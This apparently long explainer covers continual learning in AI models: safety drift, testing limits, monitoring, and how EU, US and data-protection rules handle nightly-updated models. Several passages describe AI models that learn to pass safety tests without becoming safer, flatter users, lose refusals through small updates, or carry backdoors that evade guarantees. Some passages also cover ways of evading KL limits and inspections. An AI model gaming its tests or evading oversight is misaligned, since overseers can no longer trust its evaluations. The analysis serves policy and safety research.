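Nobody in this story attacks CodeBot. Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* gives two real examples from ordinary fine-tuning. Training on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's safety training, and one researcher turned OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b back into a raw text predictor by training it on a small collection of web pages.

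A gradual change may be too small to see from one day to the next. Suppose CodeBot refuses 99% of requests for malware when it is released, so the odds of a refusal are 99 to 1, and each night's training lowers those odds by 2%. After n nights the chance of a refusal is

$$P_n = \frac{99 \times 0.98^{n}}{1 + 99 \times 0.98^{n}}$$

After one night the model refuses 98.98% of the requests, and after six months it refuses 72%. Testers would have to send each version about 1.9 million requests for the first night's change to be statistically significant. With only 1,000 requests per version, they would detect the decline after about forty nights if they compared the latest version with the original release. If they compared each version only with the previous night's, they could still have found no significant change by the time the model was helping with more than a quarter of the requests.

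### Why not test every version?

Chan's main objection is that developers cannot afford to run full safety tests continually. Before a major release, a developer runs the model through fixed sets of questions, has experts try to provoke bad behaviour and publishes the results in a model card, which Chan compares to a nutrition label. If a full round of testing took two weeks, a company that updated its model every night would be 14 versions ahead by the time the results arrived, and one on Cursor's five-hour cycle would be 67 versions ahead. The training that makes a model behave well is also too expensive to repeat after every update.

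The number of models matters as much as how often each one is updated. Chan asks her audience to imagine that every Fortune 500 company has its own model and updates it every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day.

Frequent testing can also make the tests less reliable. If the system learns from testers' conversations as it does from users', it may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. Testers can prevent this by testing a copy with learning switched off. But if the company discards every version that fails and keeps training the ones that pass, it may still end up with a model that passes the tests without being safer.

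Checks that need fewer resources could run more often. A classifier can screen a model's answers while people use it, and Chan reports that probes, which read the model's internal activity, perform about as well as classifiers built on language models with a fraction of the computation. Another method checks whether the model treats equivalent cases alike. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night. Testers can check this even after the laws change, because they compare the car's decisions with each other rather than with a list of correct answers. Chan says nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learners, and she doubts they would be enough.

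The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that researchers will find the parts of a model that produce refusals and check after each update that those parts are still there. Checking, say, 50 internal features would be much quicker than trying thousands of prompts, and it might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods for finding these features assume that the model stays the same, and researchers have no mature way to track a feature through a million updates.

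Even products that are supposed to change only at each release may change in between. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) studied one agent in commercial use and found that its performance changed at times when the company had recorded no release. Changes in who reviewed the agent's work also hid a real improvement until the researchers corrected for them. A company therefore needs to retest between updates and check that its way of measuring performance hasn't changed along with the model. *R-BED* (2026) proposes that test evidence carry an expiry date and a list of events that would invalidate it sooner, so that a company doesn't have to constantly rerun every test.

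### Memory can change behaviour too

The CodeBot article doesn't count memory as continual learning. Memory is less worrying than changes to the weights because harmful text in memory is easier to delete. But a test of the weights alone still doesn't cover the whole product.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels of continual learning. A system may adapt within one conversation, keep stored information between conversations, or change its own parameters. They describe all three with one expression. The chance that a system gives answer y to a request x is

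$$p(y \mid z, x)$$

where z is the state of the system, including its weights, its notes and the conversation so far. A frozen system without memory has the same z for every user on every day, and that is why one set of tests can describe it. Once a chatbot has stored the line "this user is a security professional and doesn't want warnings", z has changed, and the answer to the same request may change with it.

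In long conversations, existing models already become less accurate, and their safety training becomes easier to bypass. In Meta's flattery study, a short profile of the user was enough to make the 14 models agree when they shouldn't, even though their weights hadn't changed.

Storing what an agent learns as text has the advantage that testers can examine each change directly. Leshin, Shah and Timmis, in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, score edits to the skill and memory files that guide an agent. They convert each file into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare files before and after edits to learn which direction of change in those numbers goes with a trait. They tested this on 68 pairs of files for one trait. A company could use such a score to decide which edits a person should read, but it would still have to check whether the agent behaved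 as the score predicted.

### Testing how behaviour develops

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that nobody can fully test a general-purpose system after every learning step, especially if it learns separately for each user. They want testers to study its trajectory, meaning how its behaviour changes over time.

Before release, testers would put copies of the system through long series of sessions with simulated users, some ordinary and some hostile. At regular intervals they would pause the learning and run the usual tests. CodeBot's testers might discover that copies used mainly by security researchers stop refusing malware requests after three simulated months. The company would then train a monitor on the records. This second model would take a system's present state and its next inputs and predict how it will behave later. After release, the company could use the monitor to step in before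 any harmful behaviour it predicted appeared.

Testers would have to measure many kinds of behaviour, because training on one can change another. When OpenAI rewarded a model for having a "Nerdy" personality, it also began to mention goblins more often. In an experiment, researchers trained models to misbehave in one narrow way, and the models misbehaved in unrelated ways too.

The forecasts could fail if the system is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between two copies grow exponentially:

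$$d(t) = d_0 e^{\lambda t}$$

Here d₀ is the starting difference, and λ sets how fast it grows. If differences double every week, a difference of 0.1% becomes 10% in about six and a half weeks. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about three weeks. Weather forecasters face the same limit even though they understand the physics well.

Simulated sessions could also miss bad behaviour that the system settles into only after an unusual user history. Suppose one user history in 1,000 leads to it. A test with 500 simulated histories would have a 61% chance of missing it, and testers would need about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Among a million real users, each with a separate learner, about 1,000 would get the bad behaviour. Attackers would deliberately search for such a history.

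It is not clear how serious these problems are for real systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a research programme but report no experimental results, and they suggest trying the programme on today's chatbots and agents to find out. They also want developers to choose more predictable learning methods, limit how much experience a system accumulates, and pause or reverse the learning when forecasts become unreliable. They acknowledge that developers could decline to do any of this.

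A pooled model is easier to track than a million private ones because every user has the same version, with a single history of changes. But testers would have to guess what all those users will teach it.

### One company and the EU's rules for high-risk systems

Alder, an invented company, sells a chatbot in Europe and the United States. It used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train the underlying model and earns more than 500 million dollars a year. Every night Alder trains the model on the day's chats, and every morning it serves the same new version to every user. A recruitment firm has built a tool that ranks job applicants using Alder's model.

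The European Union's AI Act classes such hiring tools as high-risk. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. According to *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act, a tool becomes a new system and needs a new assessment if its purpose changes or if a change may affect its compliance. The Act calls such a change a substantial modification.

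The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Under Article 43, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. Regulators accept similar change plans for some medical devices.

The recruitment firm could probably use the exception if its tool learned in a limited way. For example, the firm could promise that the tool would adjust only how it weighs qualifications, and that its error rate would stay within two percentage points of the assessed version's. The limit needs to be measured against the assessed version, because a plan that only limited each night's change to a tenth of a point would allow a shift of 36 points in a year.

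But the firm's tool runs on a model that learns every night from millions of people outside the firm, and nobody can predict what they will teach it. If one night's chats might have made the model less fair to older applicants, the firm may need a new assessment the next morning. The firm would do better to ask Alder for a frozen version. The Act already requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs. The EU's 2026 amendments allow fines for breaching that requirement.

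If a high-risk system keeps learning, *Article 15* of the Act also requires its developer to build it to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. If the hiring tool ranked men too highly, for example, recruiters would interview and hire more men, and the tool could learn from those results that men make better candidates. The article sets no numerical limit for this risk. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's robustness and cybersecurity provisions and in the corresponding provisions for general-purpose models.

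The EU AI Act requires providers to keep monitoring high-risk systems after they go on sale, and *Recital 155* cites systems that continue to learn as one reason. These rules do little to stop a chatbot from learning to flatter its users. Ordinary conversation is not one of the Act's high-risk uses, and Article 15 addresses biased outputs rather than a company's choice to reward a model for winning users' approval.

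### The delay, and a gap for older systems

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The regulation explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

It also exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when the requirements begin, unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". This wording doesn't settle whether changes a system learns after release count as design changes. Suppose the recruitment firm launches its tool in November 2027, and the tool learns every night for three years by the same method. The firm could argue that the design has never changed, even though almost everything the tool does is different. A regulator could reply that the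 learned behaviour is part of the design. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early. However, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Who enforces the requirements depends on who built the tool. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive authority, with some exceptions, when the same company or group makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. If Alder sold its own hiring tool, it would normally answer to the AI Office. A national authority would supervise the independent recruitment firm, which doesn't control the nightly updates.

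One part of the 2026 regulation already suits a changing model better. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent such output. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report. If Alder's model learned from its users how to get around a filter, a good test result from last spring would do little to defend the company.

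### Is tomorrow's version a new model?

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as Alder's, whatever people use them for. The developer must keep its technical documentation up to date, publish a summary of its training content and have a policy on copyright. If training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission alone enforces these rules.

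The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat further training by the same developer as part of the existing model's life. Alder therefore does not create 365 new models a year, each with its own file. But its duties continue for as long as the model is on the market, so it cannot test the model only once.

Another company that retrains Alder's model may become responsible for it as a developer in its own right. The guidelines suggest that this happens when the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token. If a night's update covered 10 billion tokens and the model used 100 billion weights for each, it would need

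$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{10} = 6 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations}$$

A third of 10²⁶ is about 3.3 × 10²⁵, so the other company could update the model every night for fifteen years before reaching the threshold. Yet Chan's examples show that a small amount of training can undo a model's safety. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training would have.

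Regulators could measure the change in behaviour instead. The EU's Joint Research Centre has studied how to do this as part of deciding when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one. It considers comparing two versions' abilities or their individual answers, and using indirect measures based on how the developer modified the model. Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that don't show up in total scores. For example, if two versions each get 80% of a test right but have no wrongly answered questions in common, they disagree on 40% of the questions.

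Developers can show that they comply with the systemic-risk rules by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Goemans and colleagues cite its requirement to monitor models after release as a sign that regulation is moving beyond pre-release testing. The code also requires a company to update its risk report when something, such as further training, materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. For its most capable models, the company must generally review the report at least every six months. One ordinary night of learning would not trigger an update, but Alder would have to notice when the combined changes from many nights had materially undermined its reasoning.

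### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest requirements are for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Alder must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, and a report whenever it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

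The law has the company explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. Alder could promise a new report whenever its model scores five points higher on a test of dangerous abilities than the last version it reported on. It could also write a vaguer rule that no nightly update would ever trigger. The state can penalise Alder for breaking its own framework, but Alder has considerable freedom in writing it. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the revenue of a company this size.

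Some duties under California's SB 53 don't depend on the model's version. Alder must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or notify an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53 after amendments in 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour limit for such reports.

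Both laws deal with catastrophes, which in California's law means events such as an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. They would cover a model that gradually learned to help with biological weapons, but not one that learned to flatter lonely people or trap customers.

| Rules | What triggers a duty | Does a small nightly update trigger a new one? | Who enforces them |
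|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Putting the system on the market, or a change that may affect compliance | Not if the provider planned and assessed it in advance | National authorities or the AI Office |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Putting the model on the market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | No, but existing duties continue | The Commission |
| EU code of practice | Evidence that undermines the company's risk report, as well as regular reviews | Rarely by itself | The AI Office oversees companies that sign |
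| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model, or a serious incident | Probably not, depending on the company's framework | The state's attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as in California | Probably not | The state's attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |

A company could comply with most of these rules while its model changed a great deal through small steps. Whether a rule catches the overall change depends on which earlier version the company must compare the new one with. Only a plan for a high-risk system in the EU clearly ties the comparison to the assessed version.

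Some laws select models by the computing power used to train them. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that computing power at release becomes a poor guide to which models are dangerous if models gain abilities from their users. An audit can also miss abilities gained later. It might find that a model can't help make a biological weapon, but a pharmaceutical company could then use the model in a way that slowly and inadvertently adds that ability.

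Wilf-Townsend, who teaches law at Georgetown University, suggests that there could eventually be at least as many models as users, and that this could end regulation aimed at models. His argument is strongest for private learners. It is weaker for Alder, which has only one current model, and the authorities know who owns it. California's threshold also counts later training by the developer, so Alder cannot avoid it by doing much of its training after release.

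### Training on chats under data protection law

Alder's chats contain personal data, so the GDPR requires a legal basis for training on them. Alder could ask for consent or rely on its "legitimate interests". To rely on legitimate interests, it would have to show that the interest is genuine, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that users' rights do not outweigh it. Users would also have a right to object. Health data and other sensitive information need stronger grounds, such as explicit consent.

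A setting in a user's account cannot fully resolve this. When a woman asks the chatbot how to support her brother through treatment for depression, she also gives Alder information about him, and he may never have used the product.

Under a 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract people's information from it. Regulators have to judge this case by case, so Alder could not settle the matter by arguing that weights contain only numbers and no personal data. If Alder's model fails the test, its users' right to erasure may extend to the weights.

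Erasing chats from the weights would require the kind of retraining described earlier, and the GDPR normally gives a company one month to respond to a request, with up to two more for complex cases. Suppose Alder has 10 million European users and one in 100,000 asks for erasure each day. It gets 100 requests a day, so it handles them together once a month. By December, some requests concern chats from January, and Alder has to repeat about 330 nights of training. If each night's training takes four hours, the work takes 55 days.

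Alder could not run the nightly updates in parallel, because each one starts from the weights the previous one produced. It could merge them into one larger training run, but that would produce a different model, which would need new tests. A filter that stops the chatbot from repeating the person's details would be much cheaper, though the details might still be in the weights.

### Changed terms and orders to delete models

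The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including breaking promises about data. In February 2024 it warned that quietly changing terms of service to allow AI training could be unfair or deceptive. If Alder promised last year not to train on chats, it could probably change its policy for future chats by telling users clearly. Using the old chats without users' agreement would be much riskier. As early as 2004, the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme, over a similar retroactive change.

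A fine may not take away what a company gained from unlawful training, so the FTC has sometimes required companies to delete the resulting models. The photo-storage company Everalbum used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC alleged that it misled customers about when it applied face recognition to their photos and kept pictures after people deactivated their accounts. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with its customers' pictures. The following year WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

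The European Data Protection Board said in an opinion that regulators can order a company to erase a model it developed by processing personal data unlawfully.

Such an order would be especially severe for Alder. If unlawful chats entered the training on night 30, every later version would be built on weights that those chats had changed. A regulator that won its case after 700 nights could require Alder to go back to the version from night 29 and lose 671 nights of learning, most of which came from lawful chats. The possible loss grows every night, which gives Alder a strong reason to check its data before training. The size of the loss might also make a regulator hesitate, because millions of customers would lose the improvements too. The models in the Everalbum and WW cases were far more specialised, and deleting them would have affected far fewer people.

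### Who is liable for what a model learned?

Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination by its model. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent uses the tool. As the tool learns from the agent's work, it begins to discriminate illegally against clients without the agent intending it.

Each of the three is arguably responsible. The agent's use caused the change, but he may have had no way to notice it. The developer understands such risks best, but the model did not discriminate when the developer supplied it. The software company chose to bring a general tool into an industry with particular risks, but it didn't teach the tool to discriminate. With frozen models, the developer usually has both the knowledge and the control, so it is an obvious party to hold responsible. Continual learning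 can give control to people who know much less about the risks.

If the agent instead used Alder's shared model, Alder would still control every update and would find it harder to blame him. But the discrimination might have come from thousands of agents' conversations, and his clients would have trouble proving where it began. They would also need to know how the model behaved on the day it assessed them. Alder could help by keeping every version. At 350 gigabytes each, the earlier estimate for a compressed model like DeepSeek V3, a year of nightly checkpoints would take up about 128 terabytes, which is a small amount for such a company. But those checkpoints might contain personal data that Alder has a duty to erase, so keeping the evidence one person needs could violate another person's rights.

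The EU has partly answered the question for physical harm. Its new product liability directive applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. A manufacturer that still controls the product through updates cannot escape liability just because the defect appeared after the sale. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so the insurance agent's clients would have to rely on discrimination law.

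If models change too much to regulate, governments could instead regulate the companies that make them, by setting rules for how they assess risks, train staff and respond to incidents. Wilf-Townsend sees good reasons for this approach but doubts that it fully solves the problem, because rules about how a developer builds a model may have little effect on what users do to it later. Goemans and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, recommend supplementing rules for models with rules for companies, for the systems built on models and for the cloud services that run them.

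Rules for AI companies would work fairly well for Alder, because its own staff train the model every night. They would do little about a law firm that downloads a model and lets it learn on the firm's own server for two years. To regulate that model, a regulator would have to supervise the firm or monitor its copy. Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of individual copies could seriously intrude on people's privacy.

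## What rules could constrain the loop, and would they survive the incentives?

Rules can act on any step of the return loop: collecting users' chats, choosing what counts as success, training, testing and release. Some rules would suit the company anyway. Cursor, for example, has good reason to keep an old checkpoint in case a new one breaks customers' code. But no company gains by helping customers switch to a competitor and take what its model has learned with them, so a law or a powerful customer would have to impose that rule.

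### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers update some medical software without a new application for each change, provided the changes follow a plan the agency has already approved. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) advises makers of AI devices to describe the changes they intend to make, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess the effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

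Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung disease, has been through this process. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out in people who did not have it. The manufacturer also had to show that the update did no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set.

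The previous edition of the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), expressly covered software that updates its own model automatically. According to Mondaq's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a plan must also state whether a change will reach every device or apply only locally, a distinction close to the one between pooled and individual learning. However, the FDA has little experience with devices that learn every night. It had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, but *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers generally lock them once they are on the market.

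A change plan, which acts on training and release, would suit a narrow product, such as the hiring tool discussed earlier, better than a general chatbot. The MHRA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles shared by the British, American and Canadian regulators, keeps changes within the device's original purpose. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) adds that, for many devices, the FDA's draft excluded changes that might introduce a new risk. A general chatbot has no single purpose, and its maker cannot know what risks learning from millions of users will introduce.

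A company could get round the rule by writing a vague plan, such as a promise to "improve helpfulness". *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed a plan must be, which leaves room for this. The FDA prevents one kind of gradual drift. A manufacturer that seeks clearance for a new device on the grounds that it is equivalent to an older one must compare it with the older device as it was before any changes under the plan.

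Surgeons who want to use adaptive software have supported change plans. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, considers the plans relevant at every level of risk. But a plan can complicate a manufacturer's application and delay the launch, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. *Update Opacity* (2026) suggests that companies could voluntarily apply the EU's approach to systems that are not high-risk. That would cover ordinary chatbots, but a company could drop a voluntary plan as soon as a competitor began updating faster.

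### A fixed reference and a way back

A change plan needs a way to decide whether an update has changed the model too much. AEGIS, the system that Afdideh and colleagues built, compares every new version of a medical model with a fixed reference. It then approves the version, approves it with conditions, sends it to doctors for review or rejects it. A separate alarm signals if the version already in use has become unsafe.

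The researchers tried AEGIS on a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The reference version detected 72.3% of cases. AEGIS would reject any version that detected fewer than 65%, and it was supposed to send a version for review if detection fell more than 1.5 points below the reference. It sent a version that detected 70.2% for review but approved the next one, which detected only 69.7%. A regulator would want to know why before relying on such a rule.

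AEGIS can also detect when a model's patients have changed. With batches of 500 patients, it flagged every batch from a different hospital and none from the original one. However, it checks only the inputs, so it would detect if a chatbot's users began asking about different subjects, but not if the right answer to a familiar question had changed. Afdideh and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, and they engineered several of the sepsis tests to produce a particular decision.

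A chatbot company could try to limit every change in behaviour at once, using the KL measure from the hindsight method:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

The left side is the average distance between the new model's answers and the reference model's answers over ordinary requests x, and ε is the limit on that distance. Suppose ε is 0.02, one request in 1,000 asks for malware, and the reference model helps with 1% of those. A model that always helped would differ from the reference by at least ln 100, or about 4.6, on the malware requests. Averaged over all requests, that is only about 0.0046. The model could therefore stop refusing malware requests entirely and stay under a quarter of the limit. The company needs separate limits for dangerous requests, but it can set them only for dangers it has thought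 of.

It could also evade the rule by adopting a new reference every quarter, so that the changes it is allowed add up.

*LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) proposes that every update leave evidence that people can review, pass checks they can understand, and preserve the option of returning to an earlier version if the new one fails. For agents with memory, a company also has to be able to replay what happened. Otherwise, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), it cannot tell a real change in an agent's behaviour from normal variation.

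Rolling back to an older version does not always work. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested rollback on embodied agents, which act through a robot or simulated body, after faults such as noisy sensors appeared. It succeeded in 79.6% of attempts. The older version may have to work in the same changed conditions that made the newer one fail. A chatbot company could face a similar problem if attackers had found a way around the old version's refusals and only the new version had the fix.

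*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) would enforce the limits through expiring certificates that regulators can revoke. A system that drifted outside its permitted range would lose its certificate and could no longer operate legally. This would give a company a strong reason to stay within the range, but a regulator might hesitate to switch off an assistant that hospitals use every day. A rule that made the company return to the last approved version would be easier to enforce.

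### Mathematical guarantees

All these methods test an update after the company has made it. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, instead work out in advance which updates are safe. They look for the largest region of possible weights in which the model always meets a chosen standard:

$$\max_{T}\,|T| \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta \ \text{ for every } \theta' \in T$$

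T is the region, |T| is its size, θ′ is any setting of the weights inside it, and φ is a penalty, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The limit δ is the highest acceptable average penalty. In practice the region is a box, which sets a minimum and a maximum for each weight. If a weight must stay between 0.35 and 0.50 and a training update would raise it to 0.56, the software sets it to 0.50. The guarantee holds for any training data, even data an attacker chose.

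To check a box, the software carries ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose an input of 2 is multiplied in turn by twenty weights, each of which can be between 0.9 and 1.1. After one weight the result is between 1.8 and 2.2, but after all twenty it is between 0.24 and 13.5. In a real network, the method also ignores some relationships between the numbers, which makes the ranges wider than necessary. The box for a deep network may therefore have to be so small that the network's early layers can hardly change.

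There is also a margin for sampling error, because the company can check the standard on only N examples. If the penalty is always between 0 and 1, and the company accepts a probability β that the guarantee is wrong, the worst average penalty in the sample has to satisfy

$$\hat\phi_N \le \delta - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

With 10,000 examples, a 5% error limit and β at 5%, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points, so the worst error rate in the sample must be no more than 3.8%.

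The experiments were small. One used a three-layer convolutional network to recognise handwritten digits. Another used a larger image model but retrained only its last layer after the first task. Others trained single layers to detect hate speech or judge the tone of a text, using numerical summaries of the text from frozen commercial models. Accuracy was often close to that of ordinary methods, and the researchers could also guarantee a minimum accuracy on the original task.

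Safety limited how much the model could learn. In one experiment with digits, accuracy on a second task was 20% when the researchers looked for the largest safe box. It rose to 73% when they had sample data from that task in advance and shaped the box to suit it, though results varied widely between runs. A company whose model learns from the public does not know in advance what the public will teach it.

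The guarantee also covers only the standard the company chose. A model could keep a high score on a set of malware requests and still have a backdoor that responds to a phrase missing from the set. A company could evade the rule by choosing an easy standard. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues connect their method with the FDA's change plans. A small medical model with one measurable task seems a more realistic first use than a chatbot.

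### Notes before weights

A simpler rule would require a company to store what its product learns as readable text unless it could show that text was not good enough. People could then inspect a lesson, delete it or take it elsewhere. Some AI safety researchers favour acting early, because companies will build their other software around whichever kind of memory comes first and find it expensive to change later.

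Patel objects that notes cannot pass on a skill. He imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone, each of whom tries it once and leaves notes for the next. No set of notes will let the last student play well at the first attempt. The analogy is persuasive for beginners, but a language model may already have most of the skill it needs and lack only the facts about a particular office. The Qwen experiments suggest that notes are enough for some tasks but not others, so the rule would need exceptions.

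Under this rule, a company would give up some performance and much of its lock-in. It could technically comply by producing more notes than anyone could read, or notes in a shorthand that only its model could decode. An inspector could delete a note and test whether the corresponding behaviour disappeared.

### Inspecting the company

Patel thinks that if the model changes every day, it would make more sense for governments to inspect companies monthly or quarterly than to concentrate on one check before release. Inspectors could examine every step of the loop, including the reward, which a test of the finished model might not reveal.

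The company could prepare a well-behaved version for an inspection it knew was coming. Inspectors could prevent this by requiring it to save every version and testing some at random. Suppose 9 of the 90 nightly versions in a quarter were harmful and the company had since fixed the fault. Testing only the latest version would find nothing, but testing ten random versions would have a 67% chance of including at least one of the nine.

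Even monthly inspections would leave a fault in place for about 15 days on average. Resident evaluators, who work inside the company but answer to someone else, could respond sooner. They could read how the reward is defined, see which versions failed and ask why managers released one despite a warning. Outsiders who could only talk to ChatGPT would have had little chance of finding the flaw that METR and Redwood Research discovered in OpenAI's monitoring.

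Goemans and colleagues support closer cooperation with outside evaluators and note that developers already work with government institutes. Such cooperation would require a company to share trade secrets and might delay its releases. The company might also choose friendly evaluators or dismiss troublesome ones. Evaluators would be more independent if a regulator appointed them for a fixed term and let them report to it without the company's permission.

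Incident reporting applies after release, and it can miss gradual harm. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports about 823 AI medical devices, which found that the FDA's system could not capture a slow decline in performance because a decline does not count as an adverse event. The laws on catastrophic AI incidents have a similar gap. A better rule would also require companies to report when a product drifts past a set limit or they have to restore an old version.

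That rule could backfire. If every rollback led to bad publicity, a company might leave a faulty version in place, or stop measuring the behaviour that would reveal the fault. Confidential reporting, with penalties only for hiding a problem, would reduce that temptation. But users might then never learn that their assistant had been giving bad advice.

### Should governments wait?

Patel opposes committing to a safety regime now. He argues that nobody knows what AI will look like in a year, let alone in ten, and that a law based on today's methods could entrench an outdated and even counterproductive approach. His main example is rules built around a single release.

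Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of regulation could spread resources too thinly and create a confusing patchwork. Rules for whole companies can also become a box-ticking exercise, and licences may favour established companies over new ones. They reply that preparation takes time, and that governments which wait for the present approach to fail may have nothing ready to replace it. They do not claim that every alternative would work today.

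The case for waiting is strongest for detailed technical limits. A law requiring the box method, for instance, would impose a technique that nobody has shown to work on a full-sized chatbot. The case for waiting is weaker for rules about data, because a company cannot easily remove what its model has already learned from people's chats. Customers will also come to depend on what their models have learned, which will make later restrictions more painful. A government could act early on consent and records, and give any technical limits an expiry date.

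### Rules on collecting and sharing lessons

A rule separating individual from pooled learning would let a company adapt its product to a customer but not use her data to improve the model it sells to everyone else. This would limit collection and prevent most leaks between customers. The company would lose many useful lessons, including some its customers might be happy to share, such as how to fix a tool that fails for everyone.

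The barrier would have to cover more than the original chats. A company could summarize a customer's sessions, generate artificial examples from them, or use them to train a reward model, then claim her data had never entered the shared model. A stricter rule would forbid using anything derived from her sessions to train the shared model unless she agreed.

Consent works best when training is off by default and users lose nothing by refusing it. Google's terms failed the second condition when they required users to allow training in order to keep their chat history. Patel expects AI companies to apply stronger pressure by denying their best model to businesses that refuse. If a rule banned these practices and only one user in ten agreed, the company would have a tenth of the data. Under the earlier assumption that ten times as much use cuts errors by 20%, its model would make 25% more errors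 than if everyone had agreed. The users who agreed might also have different needs from those who refused.

A company could avoid a ban on withholding features from users who don't share their data by raising its price and offering a discount to those who do. It could call the discount payment for data, and those users would receive part of what their data is worth. But the discount would leave the loop in place and probably bring more data into it.

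A fair price for users' data would also be hard to set. Suppose a company with a million users loses $500 million a year in sales because of errors, and errors depend on use as before. If one user withdrew her data, the company would lose about $48 more a year. If 990,000 users withdrew together, it would lose about $281 million more, or $284 for each of them. Users would therefore do much better if they bargained as a group. Payment also gives people a reason to invent conversations, or to sell ones that contain their employer's secrets.

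### Why an adapter cannot simply move

Portability would let a customer switch suppliers and keep what her assistant has learned. In the switching-cost example, portable notes removed most of the cost of leaving. But notes help only if the new system uses them well. *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) describes four ways stored information can fail to help a model: the system may be unable to reach it, distort it in a summary, fail to select it at the right moment, or supply it to a model that ignores it. The old supplier could export notes in a format that made any of these failures more likely.

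Adapters are harder to move because an adapter's corrections work only when added to the base weights it was trained with. If the new model's matrices have a different size, the customer cannot add the corrections at all.

An adapter made for one model might not work on another even if their sizes matched. Suppose part of a model calculates 3a + b, where a and b are internal signals, and an adapter lowers the weight on the first signal by 2, giving a + b. Another model does the same calculation but stores the signals in the opposite order, as b + 3a. If the customer adds the same adapter to that model, it lowers the weight on b instead, giving 3a − b. When a is 1 and b is 2, both models give 5 without the adapter. With it, the first gives 3 and the second gives 1.

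In this example the customer could fix the problem by reordering the adapter. Two separately trained models usually don't match this exactly, since a signal in one may correspond to a mixture of many signals in the other. An adapter can also work badly on a newer version of the same model. If it learned to shorten emails because the old version wrote them too long, it may make them curt when the new version already writes short ones.

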